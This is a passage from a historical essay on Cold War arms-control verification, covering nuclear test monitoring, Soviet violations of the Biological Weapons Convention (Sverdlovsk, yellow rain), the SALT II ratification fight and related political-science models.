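An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), then arranged the monitoring that the governments had failed to arrange. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC wanted private scientists to monitor both countries' test sites. The physicist Frank von Hippel discussed a similar idea with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who had access to Gorbachev. The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement in May 1986, and by July an American team had taken 20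 tons of seismic equipment to Kazakhstan. Cochran, von Hippel and others describe the project in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025).

The American team could not check the yields of past Soviet tests, and the moratorium meant there were no new ones to measure. Its instruments were better suited to showing how clearly a small event would register. To demonstrate this, the Soviet Union set off 20 tons of chemical explosive (0.02 kilotons) in 1987, with instruments about 100 kilometres away. The scientists repeated the demonstration around the Nevada site in 1988.

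The project may have had more effect on opinions about Soviet secrecy. Von Hippel says the first measurements had a major impact on Congress, which had paid little attention to a test ban since 1963. Cochran recalls that a group of moderate Democrats changed their position after hearing about the work. Both men took part in the project and were recalling it almost forty years later, with reason to remember it as a success. Yet letting American seismologists work near the main Soviet test site was a bigger concession, and so a more credible signal, than the moratorium, which Gorbachev could end at any time.

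The governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Soviet explosion took place at Shagan River on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated its yield at 113 kilotons, using seismic records from distant stations and calibration curves worked out beforehand. Their estimate was very close to the hydrodynamic measurements at the site.

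This was a good test because the rival formulas gave different yields for the same magnitude. The lower constant in the table would have given about 225 kilotons. The on-site result supported the correction for bias, and with it the earlier findings that the Soviet Union had broadly kept to the limit. The correction also applied to past tests, because the rock had not changed. In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of some old Shagan River tests, and adding them barely changed the calibration.

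The experiment left some doubt about individual explosions. Sykes and Ekstrom put the uncertainty of their combined estimate at a factor of 1.28 with 68% confidence, or 88 to 145 kilotons. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the seismic records alone would leave about a one-in-eight chance that the bomb had exceeded 150 kilotons. Seismologists also divide Shagan River into areas that transmit signals slightly differently, so one explosion could not calibrate the whole site perfectly. The remaining errors were too small to support a claim that the Soviet Union had routinely tested at twice the limit, but a slight violation could still have gone unnoticed.

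Seismologists had answered most of the question before any American went to Shagan River, but the argument continued. On-site measurement gave officials who distrusted the seismologists a result they could check themselves. This became possible only when Moscow changed its policy. In 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn an offer of three inspections a year. Gorbachev's government let in foreign scientists and their equipment within about two months of signing an agreement with a private group. Cochran thought Velikhov was using such visits to help Gorbachev open up secret institutions, a purpose unrelated to the accuracy of seismometers.

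By 1990 the two governments had negotiated new verification protocols, including rights to take measurements at each other's test sites, and they ratified the 1974 treaty that year. Van der Vink and Paine write that the negotiations changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. The treaty's limit did not change, and both countries could still test weapons of up to 150 kilotons underground.

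## The Biological Weapons Convention and Soviet cheating

The test-ban negotiators argued for years over a few inspections, but in 1972 the same governments banned biological weapons without any. The Soviet Union then violated the ban secretly and on an enormous scale, so the Americans who had expected it to cheat were right. Suspicion did not prevent this agreement, which failed because the Soviet Union did not want to keep it.

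### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other work. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. Earlier talks had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed separating them until 1971. It then settled the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg's written testimony for the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), states that the agreed text omitted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

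The United States had less reason to insist on inspectors than in the test-ban talks. It had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so the treaty required little more of it, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it trusted the Soviet Union.

Inspection would also have been difficult. The convention allows a state to keep small amounts of dangerous microbes for vaccines and other protective or peaceful work, so an inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would still have to work out what it was for. The equipment can also have both peaceful and military uses. Tucker (2001) notes in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* that steel tanks like those used to make beer and antibiotics can produce fungal poisons by the ton.

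American disarmament also weakened the penalty for cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the main reward for Soviet restraint was that the United States would have no biological weapons, and the United States had already given them up. By cheating, the Soviet Union risked embarrassment and perhaps American rearmament, but the United States had not made its disarmament conditional on Soviet compliance.

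### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The programme became illegal in March 1975, when the convention entered into force, and the government lied about it for decades. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that ran military industry.

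The Soviet programme comprised 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The programme had a staff of 65,000, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the standard history, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

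After 1972, Soviet scientists tried to use molecular genetics to make microbes that could overcome vaccines and antibiotics. In 1990, however, the stockpiles still held only conventional strains, and the aircraft that would have carried them could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. The likely targets were China, Europe and NATO's forces there.

Satellites could not have revealed most of this because, unlike the large radar at Krasnoyarsk, another proven Soviet violation, it was going on indoors.

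### What Moscow believed about Washington

American agencies gave Soviet leaders reason to think the United States was cheating too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

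Nixon's decision was the sort of unilateral concession that Osgood recommended, and destroying the stockpiles should have made it a credible signal. But the double agent was telling Moscow that the decision was a fraud. A Soviet official who believed him had no reason to think better of American intentions and might reasonably have thought worse of them.

The effect of this deception is hard to judge, and Leitenberg's own published views on it differ. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that his book with Zilinskas raised the possibility that the false stories led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The newspaper also reported that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing so. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the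 decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, and noted that the Central Committee documents he had seen never mention the American messages. Those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is poor evidence of what leaders thought in 1971. The interviews are better evidence, although former officials were recalling decisions made decades earlier.

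The two views are compatible if the deception influenced the size of the anthrax work but not the decision to cheat. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so its managers did not need an American rival to justify it. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating. Because the Soviet weapons were secret, they could not deter an American biological attack, though leaders could still have wanted them for retaliation if deterrence failed. On the available evidence, a mistaken belief about the United States probably helped officials defend the programme and may have enlarged it, but it does not explain why the programme existed.

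Soviet public statements are even less useful as evidence of belief. From 1949 until the 1980s the Soviet Union repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg says all of these accusations were fabrications. At least the people who invented them, then, portrayed the United States as an enemy using claims they did not believe.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

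In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American officials said the victims had inhaled spores from a military plant.

The dispute lasted until the Soviet Union had collapsed and outsiders could visit the city. In 1992 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led a team there that interviewed doctors and victims' families, visited cemeteries and examined tissue that local pathologists had kept from autopsies. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) compared where the victims had lived and worked with the weather. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died of anthrax further along the same line. The line ran parallel to a northerly wind that had blown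 shortly before the outbreak. The researchers concluded that spores had escaped from the facility into the air.

This evidence was strong because bad meat from one butcher might have caused a cluster of cases, but there would have been no reason to expect that cluster to follow the wind out of the city. Infection Control Today reports that people died up to three miles from the plant, and that animals, which are more susceptible, died more than 25 miles away. Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

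The number of deaths remains uncertain. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which used the outbreak to test a disease-warning system, gives 77 confirmed cases of inhalation anthrax and 68 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, and witness estimates of about 105 deaths. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The official death toll was close to the later count of 68, so the main Soviet lie was about the cause.

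The outbreak alone could not have proved a violation of the convention, because as little as several milligrams of spores may have escaped, an amount that a state could lawfully keep for vaccine research. It did prove that the Soviet military was working with airborne anthrax and that the government had lied about the accident. Defectors and documents revealed the wider programme.

### Yellow rain

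In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia and using them itself in Afghanistan. If he was right, the Soviet Union had violated the convention, which covers toxins as well as microbes. Most of the witnesses were refugees from the Hmong, a hill people whose fighters had worked with the CIA in Laos. They described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and left people vomiting blood. By the end of 1981, refugees and resistance groups had reported 384 attacks in Laos and Cambodia and more than 7,000 deaths.

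Some physical evidence supported the American charge. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins produced by moulds that grow on grain. Chester Mirocha of the University of Minnesota then found three of these toxins in a plant sample said to come from a Cambodian battlefield. He and another American chemist, Joseph Rosen, reported further positive results, including some from the blood and tissue of alleged victims. Defectors also described Soviet involvement in chemical warfare. In February 1982 American intelligence agencies acknowledged that they lacked scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

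A month earlier, a British government scientist had put a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to help the poison stay in victims' lungs. Watson called it "a very clever, clever mixture". This explanation closely matches Jervis's hypothesis that people fit new evidence to the theory they already hold.

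A simpler explanation was that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The pollen in them came from plants common in Southeast Asia, no two spots had the same mixture, and the grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them. In Thailand in 1984, Meselson and two bee specialists watched a swarm, too high to be easily seen, cover an acre or more with yellow droppings in a few minutes. A similar shower had frightened Chinese villagers in 1976, and they had also called it yellow rain. Meselson and Robinson (2008) report in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that government laboratories in several countries could not distinguish the supposed weapon from the droppings of wild honeybees.

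Droppings could not explain the toxins, so the two sides argued over the laboratory results. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British scientists found none in about 70 samples, including portions of some that Mirocha had reported as positive. Defenders of the charge replied that the laboratories had tested the samples months late, and that these toxins can vanish from a leaf's surface in under a week. The delay weakens the negative results without making the positive ones reliable. Refugees had usually collected the samples themselves, nobody had kept a secure record of who handled them, and Mirocha had published only a small fraction of his results from comparison samples. Meselson suggested that any real traces in people's blood came from mouldy food. Watson and others answered that nobody had documented such food poisoning in the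 region.

American officials also asked why bees would defecate only on villages that were resisting communist governments. The reported attacks matched independent intelligence on military operations surprisingly well. But the Americans had gathered most of their accounts in camps run by former Hmong army officers, who chose the interviewees. The interviewers asked leading questions, and many refugees hoped that cooperating would help them get asylum in the West. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin reviewed the records of 217 interviews and found that only five people had described all the symptoms in Haig's report. Nobody recovered a contaminated shell or bomb fragment.

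The United States has never withdrawn the charge over Laos and Cambodia, although Robert Gates, while seeking confirmation as CIA director in 1991, called the allegation about Afghanistan false. Meselson and Robinson consider the affair discredited and think the evidence points to riot-control agents at most. In 2001, Tucker thought Vietnamese or Laotian forces might have used some unidentified chemical, and noted that Watson and other analysts still stood by their conclusion. Alibek doubted the toxin story but did not know every part of the secret Soviet programme. The bee explanation accounts for the yellow material far better than a weapon does. It cannot rule out every reported attack, but nobody has produced good evidence of a Soviet toxin weapon in Laos or Cambodia.

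### One suspicion, two accusations

American officials made both accusations believing that the Soviet Union would break the convention and lie about it, which it was doing. A correct general belief makes a particular charge more likely, but confirming the charge still requires evidence that would look different if it were false. The line of deaths at Sverdlovsk was evidence of this kind. The refugee interviews weren't, because interviewees were selected because they said they had seen attacks, and were asked questions that assumed attacks, so they would have described attacks whether or not any had happened.

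Hostile images of the Soviet Union probably helped American officials doubt the Soviet story about meat, but the proof came from outside scientists once they had access. In Southeast Asia, the same images helped lead officials to treat a hypothesis as a finding. Meselson's investigations supported the American government in one case and contradicted it in the other, so a bias towards either superpower would not explain his results.

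The Carter administration had protested privately about chemical attacks in 1979, before Ronald Reagan took office, and some analysts still believed the yellow rain charge twenty years later, which suggests that the charge was sincere. But three US Army scientists wrote in 1994 that the government had released the allegation early for political effect, and called the inquiry "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation". Officials also relied on secret intelligence that outsiders could not check. According to Tucker, most of the other countries that investigated kept their findings to themselves, because of the Reagan administration's confrontational stance and because they feared harming arms control. A careful inquiry might have won the United States more outside support.

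### The inspections of the 1990s

In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet biological weapons laboratory defected to Britain, and American and British officials soon had an inside account of the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their senior officials privately pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to shut the programme down. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

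Gorbachev had let American seismologists set up instruments near his main nuclear test site. That concession was good evidence of what he wanted for nuclear testing, but it turned out to be poor evidence about biological weapons. He may also have had less control over them. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about the programme, and by 1990 Gorbachev faced food shortages, independence movements and a challenge from Boris Yeltsin.

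In 1992 Yeltsin, now leader of an independent Russia, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officers in charge, but he left them in their posts. After further defections, Britain and the United States obtained the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, in which Russia agreed to allow access to its military biological facilities. From 1993 until the talks ended in 1996, Russian negotiators stalled over how this access would work.

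Relations between Washington and Moscow were far friendlier in those years than in 1963 or 1979, yet inspectors still could not get into the military sites, which suggests that hostile images were not the main obstacle. The officials who had run the programme kept control of the sites and could outlast a president who had lost interest. Western governments had more success at the civilian facilities, where American and European aid for conversion to peaceful work gave scientists a reason to let foreigners in. The defence ministry apparently saw no reason to do the same.

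Three major military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. He did not claim to know what was inside them. As with Iraq in the 1990s, secrecy alone does not prove that there were weapons.

### Verification talks since 2001

Other members of the convention tried to add the inspections that the superpowers had left out. Government experts began studying verification methods in 1991, and negotiators in Geneva later drafted a protocol that included procedures for investigating alleged attacks. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats but would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. Khrushchev had worried about the same trade-off between transparency and security.

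Some of that biodefence work looked much like weapons work. Between 1997 and 2000, a CIA contractor secretly studied how well Soviet-designed bomblets would spread a biological agent. The CIA could describe this as research into a threat, but a Russian official who already suspected the United States was unlikely to find it reassuring.

Washington opposed verification for more than two decades. Then, on 23 September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) objects that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advises governments to spend less time analysing the details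 and more on using the political opening. Both points seem fair, since even a vague offer can restart talks, though it gives no evidence that the method would work.

Software that screens for rare violations can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it screens 5,000 biological facilities in a rival's country, five of which are making weapons. It correctly flags 90% of the illegal sites and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. It would raise about 104 alarms, and only four or five would point to weapons. Someone would still have to visit the flagged sites to find out which, and a government with a strong enemy image of its rival could treat all the alarms as confirmation that the rival was cheating.

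Accusations of this kind continue. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that he produced no supporting documents. The convention's 189 parties have no binding way to check such a claim and exchange only voluntary annual declarations about their biological work.

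A working group has been trying to agree on ways to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group made its clearest progress that month on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology. Delegations remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some wanted easier access for peaceful uses, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers.

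## SALT II and the fight over ratification

In the SALT talks, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile silos, submarines and bombers. Satellites can count these, but they cannot see the work inside buildings that the Biological Weapons Convention banned. The Senate approved the 1972 SALT agreements by 88 votes to 2, but it never voted on the 1979 treaty, SALT II. The argument over SALT II was partly about monitoring, but much of it was about what Soviet leaders wanted and whether senators could trust President Jimmy Carter's judgement of them.

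### What the agreements limited

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement of the same year froze new construction of long-range missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, and it capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the smaller numbers partly because it led in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry warheads to several targets. Neither agreement limited MIRVs.

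SALT II limited each side equally, to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. No more than 1,200 of the missiles could carry MIRVs, and no more than 820 of those could be on land. The Soviet Union kept 308 launchers for very large missiles, which had no American equivalent and could each carry up to ten warheads.

Both sides relied on national technical means, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to observe. Satellites could spot a silo during the months it took to dig, but they couldn't show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The negotiators agreed that once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. Verifying the count then depended on monitoring flight tests, partly by intercepting telemetry, the radio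 data a missile sends back in flight. SALT II banned the encryption of telemetry where it would impede verification. But the United States had just lost two listening posts in the Iranian revolution, so doubts about its ability to monitor the tests were reasonable.

### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside critics write a rival to the agency's annual estimate of Soviet forces. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the main panel, known as Team B, which included Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator. The panel complained that CIA analysts counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded from Soviet history and military writings that Moscow rejected mutual deterrence, wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and used arms talks to help gain superiority.

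Nitze and others founded the Committee on the Present Danger that November to make this case in public, and it became one of the most effective opponents of SALT II. Other critics reasoned similarly. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* quoted Frank Barnett's view that the Politburo used arms talks in a grand design to shift the balance of power, and the strategist Colin Gray's view that the Soviet Union had no choice but to wage a long conflict against the United States. Alexiev (1985), in *Of arms control, summit meetings, and the politics of make-believe*, attributed Soviet hostility to insecurity instead, arguing that the mere existence of the Western alternative threatened the Soviet system. He still thought a stable relationship was possible if the United States had strong defences.

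If a rival's hostility comes from the nature of its system, no single concession is strong evidence against that hostility. Team B came close to assuming inherent bad faith when it considered how the Soviet navy might hunt American submarines. It had no evidence that the navy had deployed detectors that didn't rely on sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed some that American intelligence had missed. On that reasoning, either finding the detectors or failing to find them would support the same conclusion.

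The critics had grounds for suspicion. American estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and nobody could safely assume that Soviet generals reasoned like American ones. But several of Team B's estimates were too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed from about 1976, the year Team B warned of an intensifying build-up.

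### The vulnerable silos

Nitze's military argument was that SALT II would leave American missile silos vulnerable to a Soviet first strike. Under the treaty, the 308 large Soviet missiles could carry 3,080 warheads, and aiming two at each of the 1,054 American silos would take only 2,108. The surviving American submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy hardened silos. A president could fire them at Soviet cities, but the Soviets could then strike American cities, so he might give in. In a widely read *Foreign Affairs* article, Nitze warned that this would give Moscow "the potential for a military and political victory if deterrence failed".

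The danger depended on how accurate the Soviet warheads were. A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo as

P = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ C)²),

where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo and C is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. As an illustration, suppose that R is one and a half times C. Each warhead then has a 79% chance of success, and about 47 silos survive an attack with two warheads on each. If the warheads are only half as accurate, the chance falls to 32% and about 480 silos survive.

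*Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) reports that Soviet engineers were struggling to make their MIRVs accurate enough to attack silos, and that Washington did not know it. Washington also overestimated how well Soviet silos would withstand an American attack. It thought as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles would survive, when the true figure in 1979 was about 300. By American estimates, 75% of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles in 1980, compared with 24% of American warheads. The United States was therefore much less exposed to a first strike than the Soviet Union, the opposite of what Nitze feared.

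Nitze could not have known all this, and planning for better Soviet missiles was sensible. Carter took the threat seriously enough that he planned to move new missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, says the two men differed over whether SALT II would buy time for a more ambitious agenda. It also attributes some of Nitze's attacks to spite, because Carter had left him out of the administration. That motive is a reason to examine Nitze's judgement more closely, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

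### The same fear in Moscow

Cameron writes that by the late 1970s Soviet officials similarly feared that the United States was building forces to win a nuclear war or make them submit in a crisis. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed a missile research institute, recalled telling the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter aggression. His argument eventually prevailed, and from 1974 the Soviet Union put its new missiles in stronger silos. His account counts against Team B's claim that Moscow rejected deterrence, although he was describing his own success in a memoir.

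*Perceived Images* (Frei, 1986), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compared how the American and Soviet governments described each other. Frei used official texts from about the previous five years, supplemented by interviews in Washington and Moscow. He also surveyed American academic writing on whether the Soviet Union was struggling for victory and how far ideology or an obsession with security drove it. The institute's director, Liviu Bota, wrote in the foreword that the study revealed a confrontation of "irreconcilable views".

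Frei argued that these views shaped disarmament talks because a government bases its proposals, and its responses to the other side's, on what it assumes the other side intends. The proposals are therefore hard to understand without knowing those assumptions. He acknowledged that he had studied declared policy, which is often more rigid than actual policy, but thought such statements still limited what governments could agree to. Bota concluded that talks could progress if negotiators faced the differences openly.

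Frei's texts are better evidence of how each side portrayed the other as an adversary than of what it believed. He thought that cooperative themes had been stronger in the early 1970s and that competitive ones had returned, but he did not set out to trace change. His study therefore can't show whether hostile language contributed to the failure of the talks or followed it.

### Carter's search for votes

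Carter had a reputation as a dove by the time he signed SALT II in June 1979. He had set a goal of eliminating nuclear weapons in his inaugural address and had since cancelled the B-1 bomber. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) uses White House papers to reconstruct how he looked for a senator whose support would reassure the others. Two days after the elections of November 1978, Madeleine Albright of the National Security Council staff calculated that he had to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators.

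Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had backed Carter on the Panama Canal treaties but wanted to run for president, and he came out against SALT II in June. That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators treated as an authority on defence. Nunn had some concerns about verification, but he mainly wanted more defence spending. In August he and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5%, when Carter had requested 3%. Carter resisted, partly because of high inflation and partly because some liberal senators objected to a treaty that led to more arms. He conceded part of the increase in October, and on 12 December he announced a rise of about 4%.

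Events abroad weakened Carter's case for ratifying SALT II. In August 1979 the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba caused an uproar that delayed the hearings and drew attention to verification, although the brigade had been there since the missile crisis of 1962. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November. On 17 December Nunn and eighteen other senators wrote to Carter that the United States was slipping behind the Soviet Union militarily. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan days later, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone the vote.

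The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thought the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid to late August. The nineteen senators' letter suggests that by December the outcome was uncertain even before the invasion, which then ended any remaining chance of approval. The invasion was strong evidence that Moscow would use force against a weak neighbour, but weaker evidence that it would secretly dig missile silos, which satellites would have seen. Senators could still reasonably conclude that it was a bad time to limit American weapons, or that the Soviet government should be punished for its conduct.

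Each government nevertheless said it would respect the unratified limits as long as the other did. Reagan thought the Soviet Union aggressive and dishonest, and he had denounced SALT II before taking office. But he broadly observed it until 1986, preferring a limit on Soviet missiles to none.

### How the ratification premium works

Carter's concession to Nunn is an example of the ratification premium. Kreps and colleagues use a model to explain why doves usually have to concede more than hawks to win ratification. They define a hawk as someone who values the country's international position highly relative to spending at home. This definition does not depend on an enemy image, so a hawk in this sense may judge the rival quite accurately.

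In their model, a politician's satisfaction with the country's level of military effort is

U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f),

where m is the share of resources the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains to spend at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by how much the politician cares about it.

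Suppose both countries spend 25% and a treaty would cut both to 15%. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 25%.

| | No treaty | Both comply | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.6) | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Moderate (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Hawk (g = 1.4) | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.38 |

The dove, the moderate and the hawk all gain from a treaty if both countries comply. If the rival cheats, the moderate and the hawk end up worse off than with no treaty, while the dove is still slightly better off because he wanted to cut spending anyway. Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply. When a hawkish president signs, they can infer that he expects compliance, because he would lose if the rival broke the treaty. A very dovish president might sign either way, so senators learn little from his signature.

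An expert senator who is more hawkish than the others can supply the missing reassurance. He may want smaller cuts than the treaty makes, or want to deny a victory to a president of the other party, so the president offers him a concession for his endorsement, usually military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict. The endorsement remains informative even when everyone knows about the concession, because a hawk would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and other senators can see how much he received.

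Kreps and colleagues tested the argument on two pairs of treaties. The later pair is the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002, and New START, which Barack Obama signed in 2010.

| Treaty | President | What he offered for support | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Nixon | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber and other defence increases | 88–2 |
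| SALT II | Carter | Defence growth of about 4% a year, up from 3% | None |
| SORT | Bush | Almost nothing | 95–0 |
| New START | Obama | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years | 71–26 |

Nixon also made concessions, but his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said the administration was "determined to do" them "anyway". Nixon made them mainly to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, while Carter had to satisfy senators as well. Obama offered $80 billion when he submitted New START in May 2010 and added $4.1 billion in November, after Republicans had made large gains in the midterm elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican whose support he had sought in at least thirty exchanges, withdrew it anyway. Bob Corker, another Republican, endorsed the treaty with the same package.

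The second pair, SORT and New START, is especially useful for judging how much verification mattered. SORT had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one in an earlier treaty. Senator John Kerry called the treaty flimsy, but the Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen it, then approved it unanimously. New START had a newly negotiated inspection system, yet 26 senators voted against the treaty. Kyl and Senator Jeff Sessions objected to Obama's eagerness for a deal, which Sessions linked to Obama's wish for a world without nuclear weapons.

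Four treaties can't prove the theory, because their circumstances also differed. Relations with Russia were good in 2002, but by 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia. Kreps and colleagues admit that partisanship has the same effect as hawkishness in their model, so Republicans may have opposed New START because Obama was a Democrat. Obama also agreed that some modernisation was necessary, so only part of the $85 billion was the price of ratification. A longer list of American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties since 1945 shows a similar pattern. No treaty signed by a Republican president drew more than six votes against in the Senate, but four of the five treaties signed by Democrats that reached a vote drew at least fifteen. Republican presidents may have signed treaties that were easier to approve.

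### Peace offers from hawks and doves

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by changing only the president's reputation. In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked 1,200 Americans about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. Some read that he was known as a hawk, others that he was known as a dove. He then either left American forces as they were or withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises.

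In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), withdrawal increased disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. When participants also learned that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove still lost support. People were more confident that the policy served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they thought he was more moderate than his reputation. Mattes and Weeks acknowledge that earlier research was less consistent.

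These results support the idea that a record of hostility makes it easier for a leader to win public support for conciliation. But the imaginary president's withdrawal was one-sided. A treaty that also bound China and let inspectors check compliance might have reduced the dove's disadvantage, because people would have had less need to rely on his judgement.

A hawkish reputation can also harm relations with the rival. In surveys in 2021, Americans were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that a Russian leader who closed one Arctic base wanted peace if he had a reputation as a dove. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that whether a hawk or a dove is better depends on whether the leader answers to voters. An elected hawk can persuade a suspicious public. An autocrat has less need to persuade the public, and the officials who can remove him are usually well informed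 about foreign affairs, so an autocratic dove is freer to make concessions. Goldfien's two supporting cases, Reagan with Gorbachev and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin with President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, were both successes, so they are better evidence that pairing an elected hawk with an autocratic dove can work than of how often it does.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The strongest evidence for the critics' view of Soviet compliance came after the fight over SALT II. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

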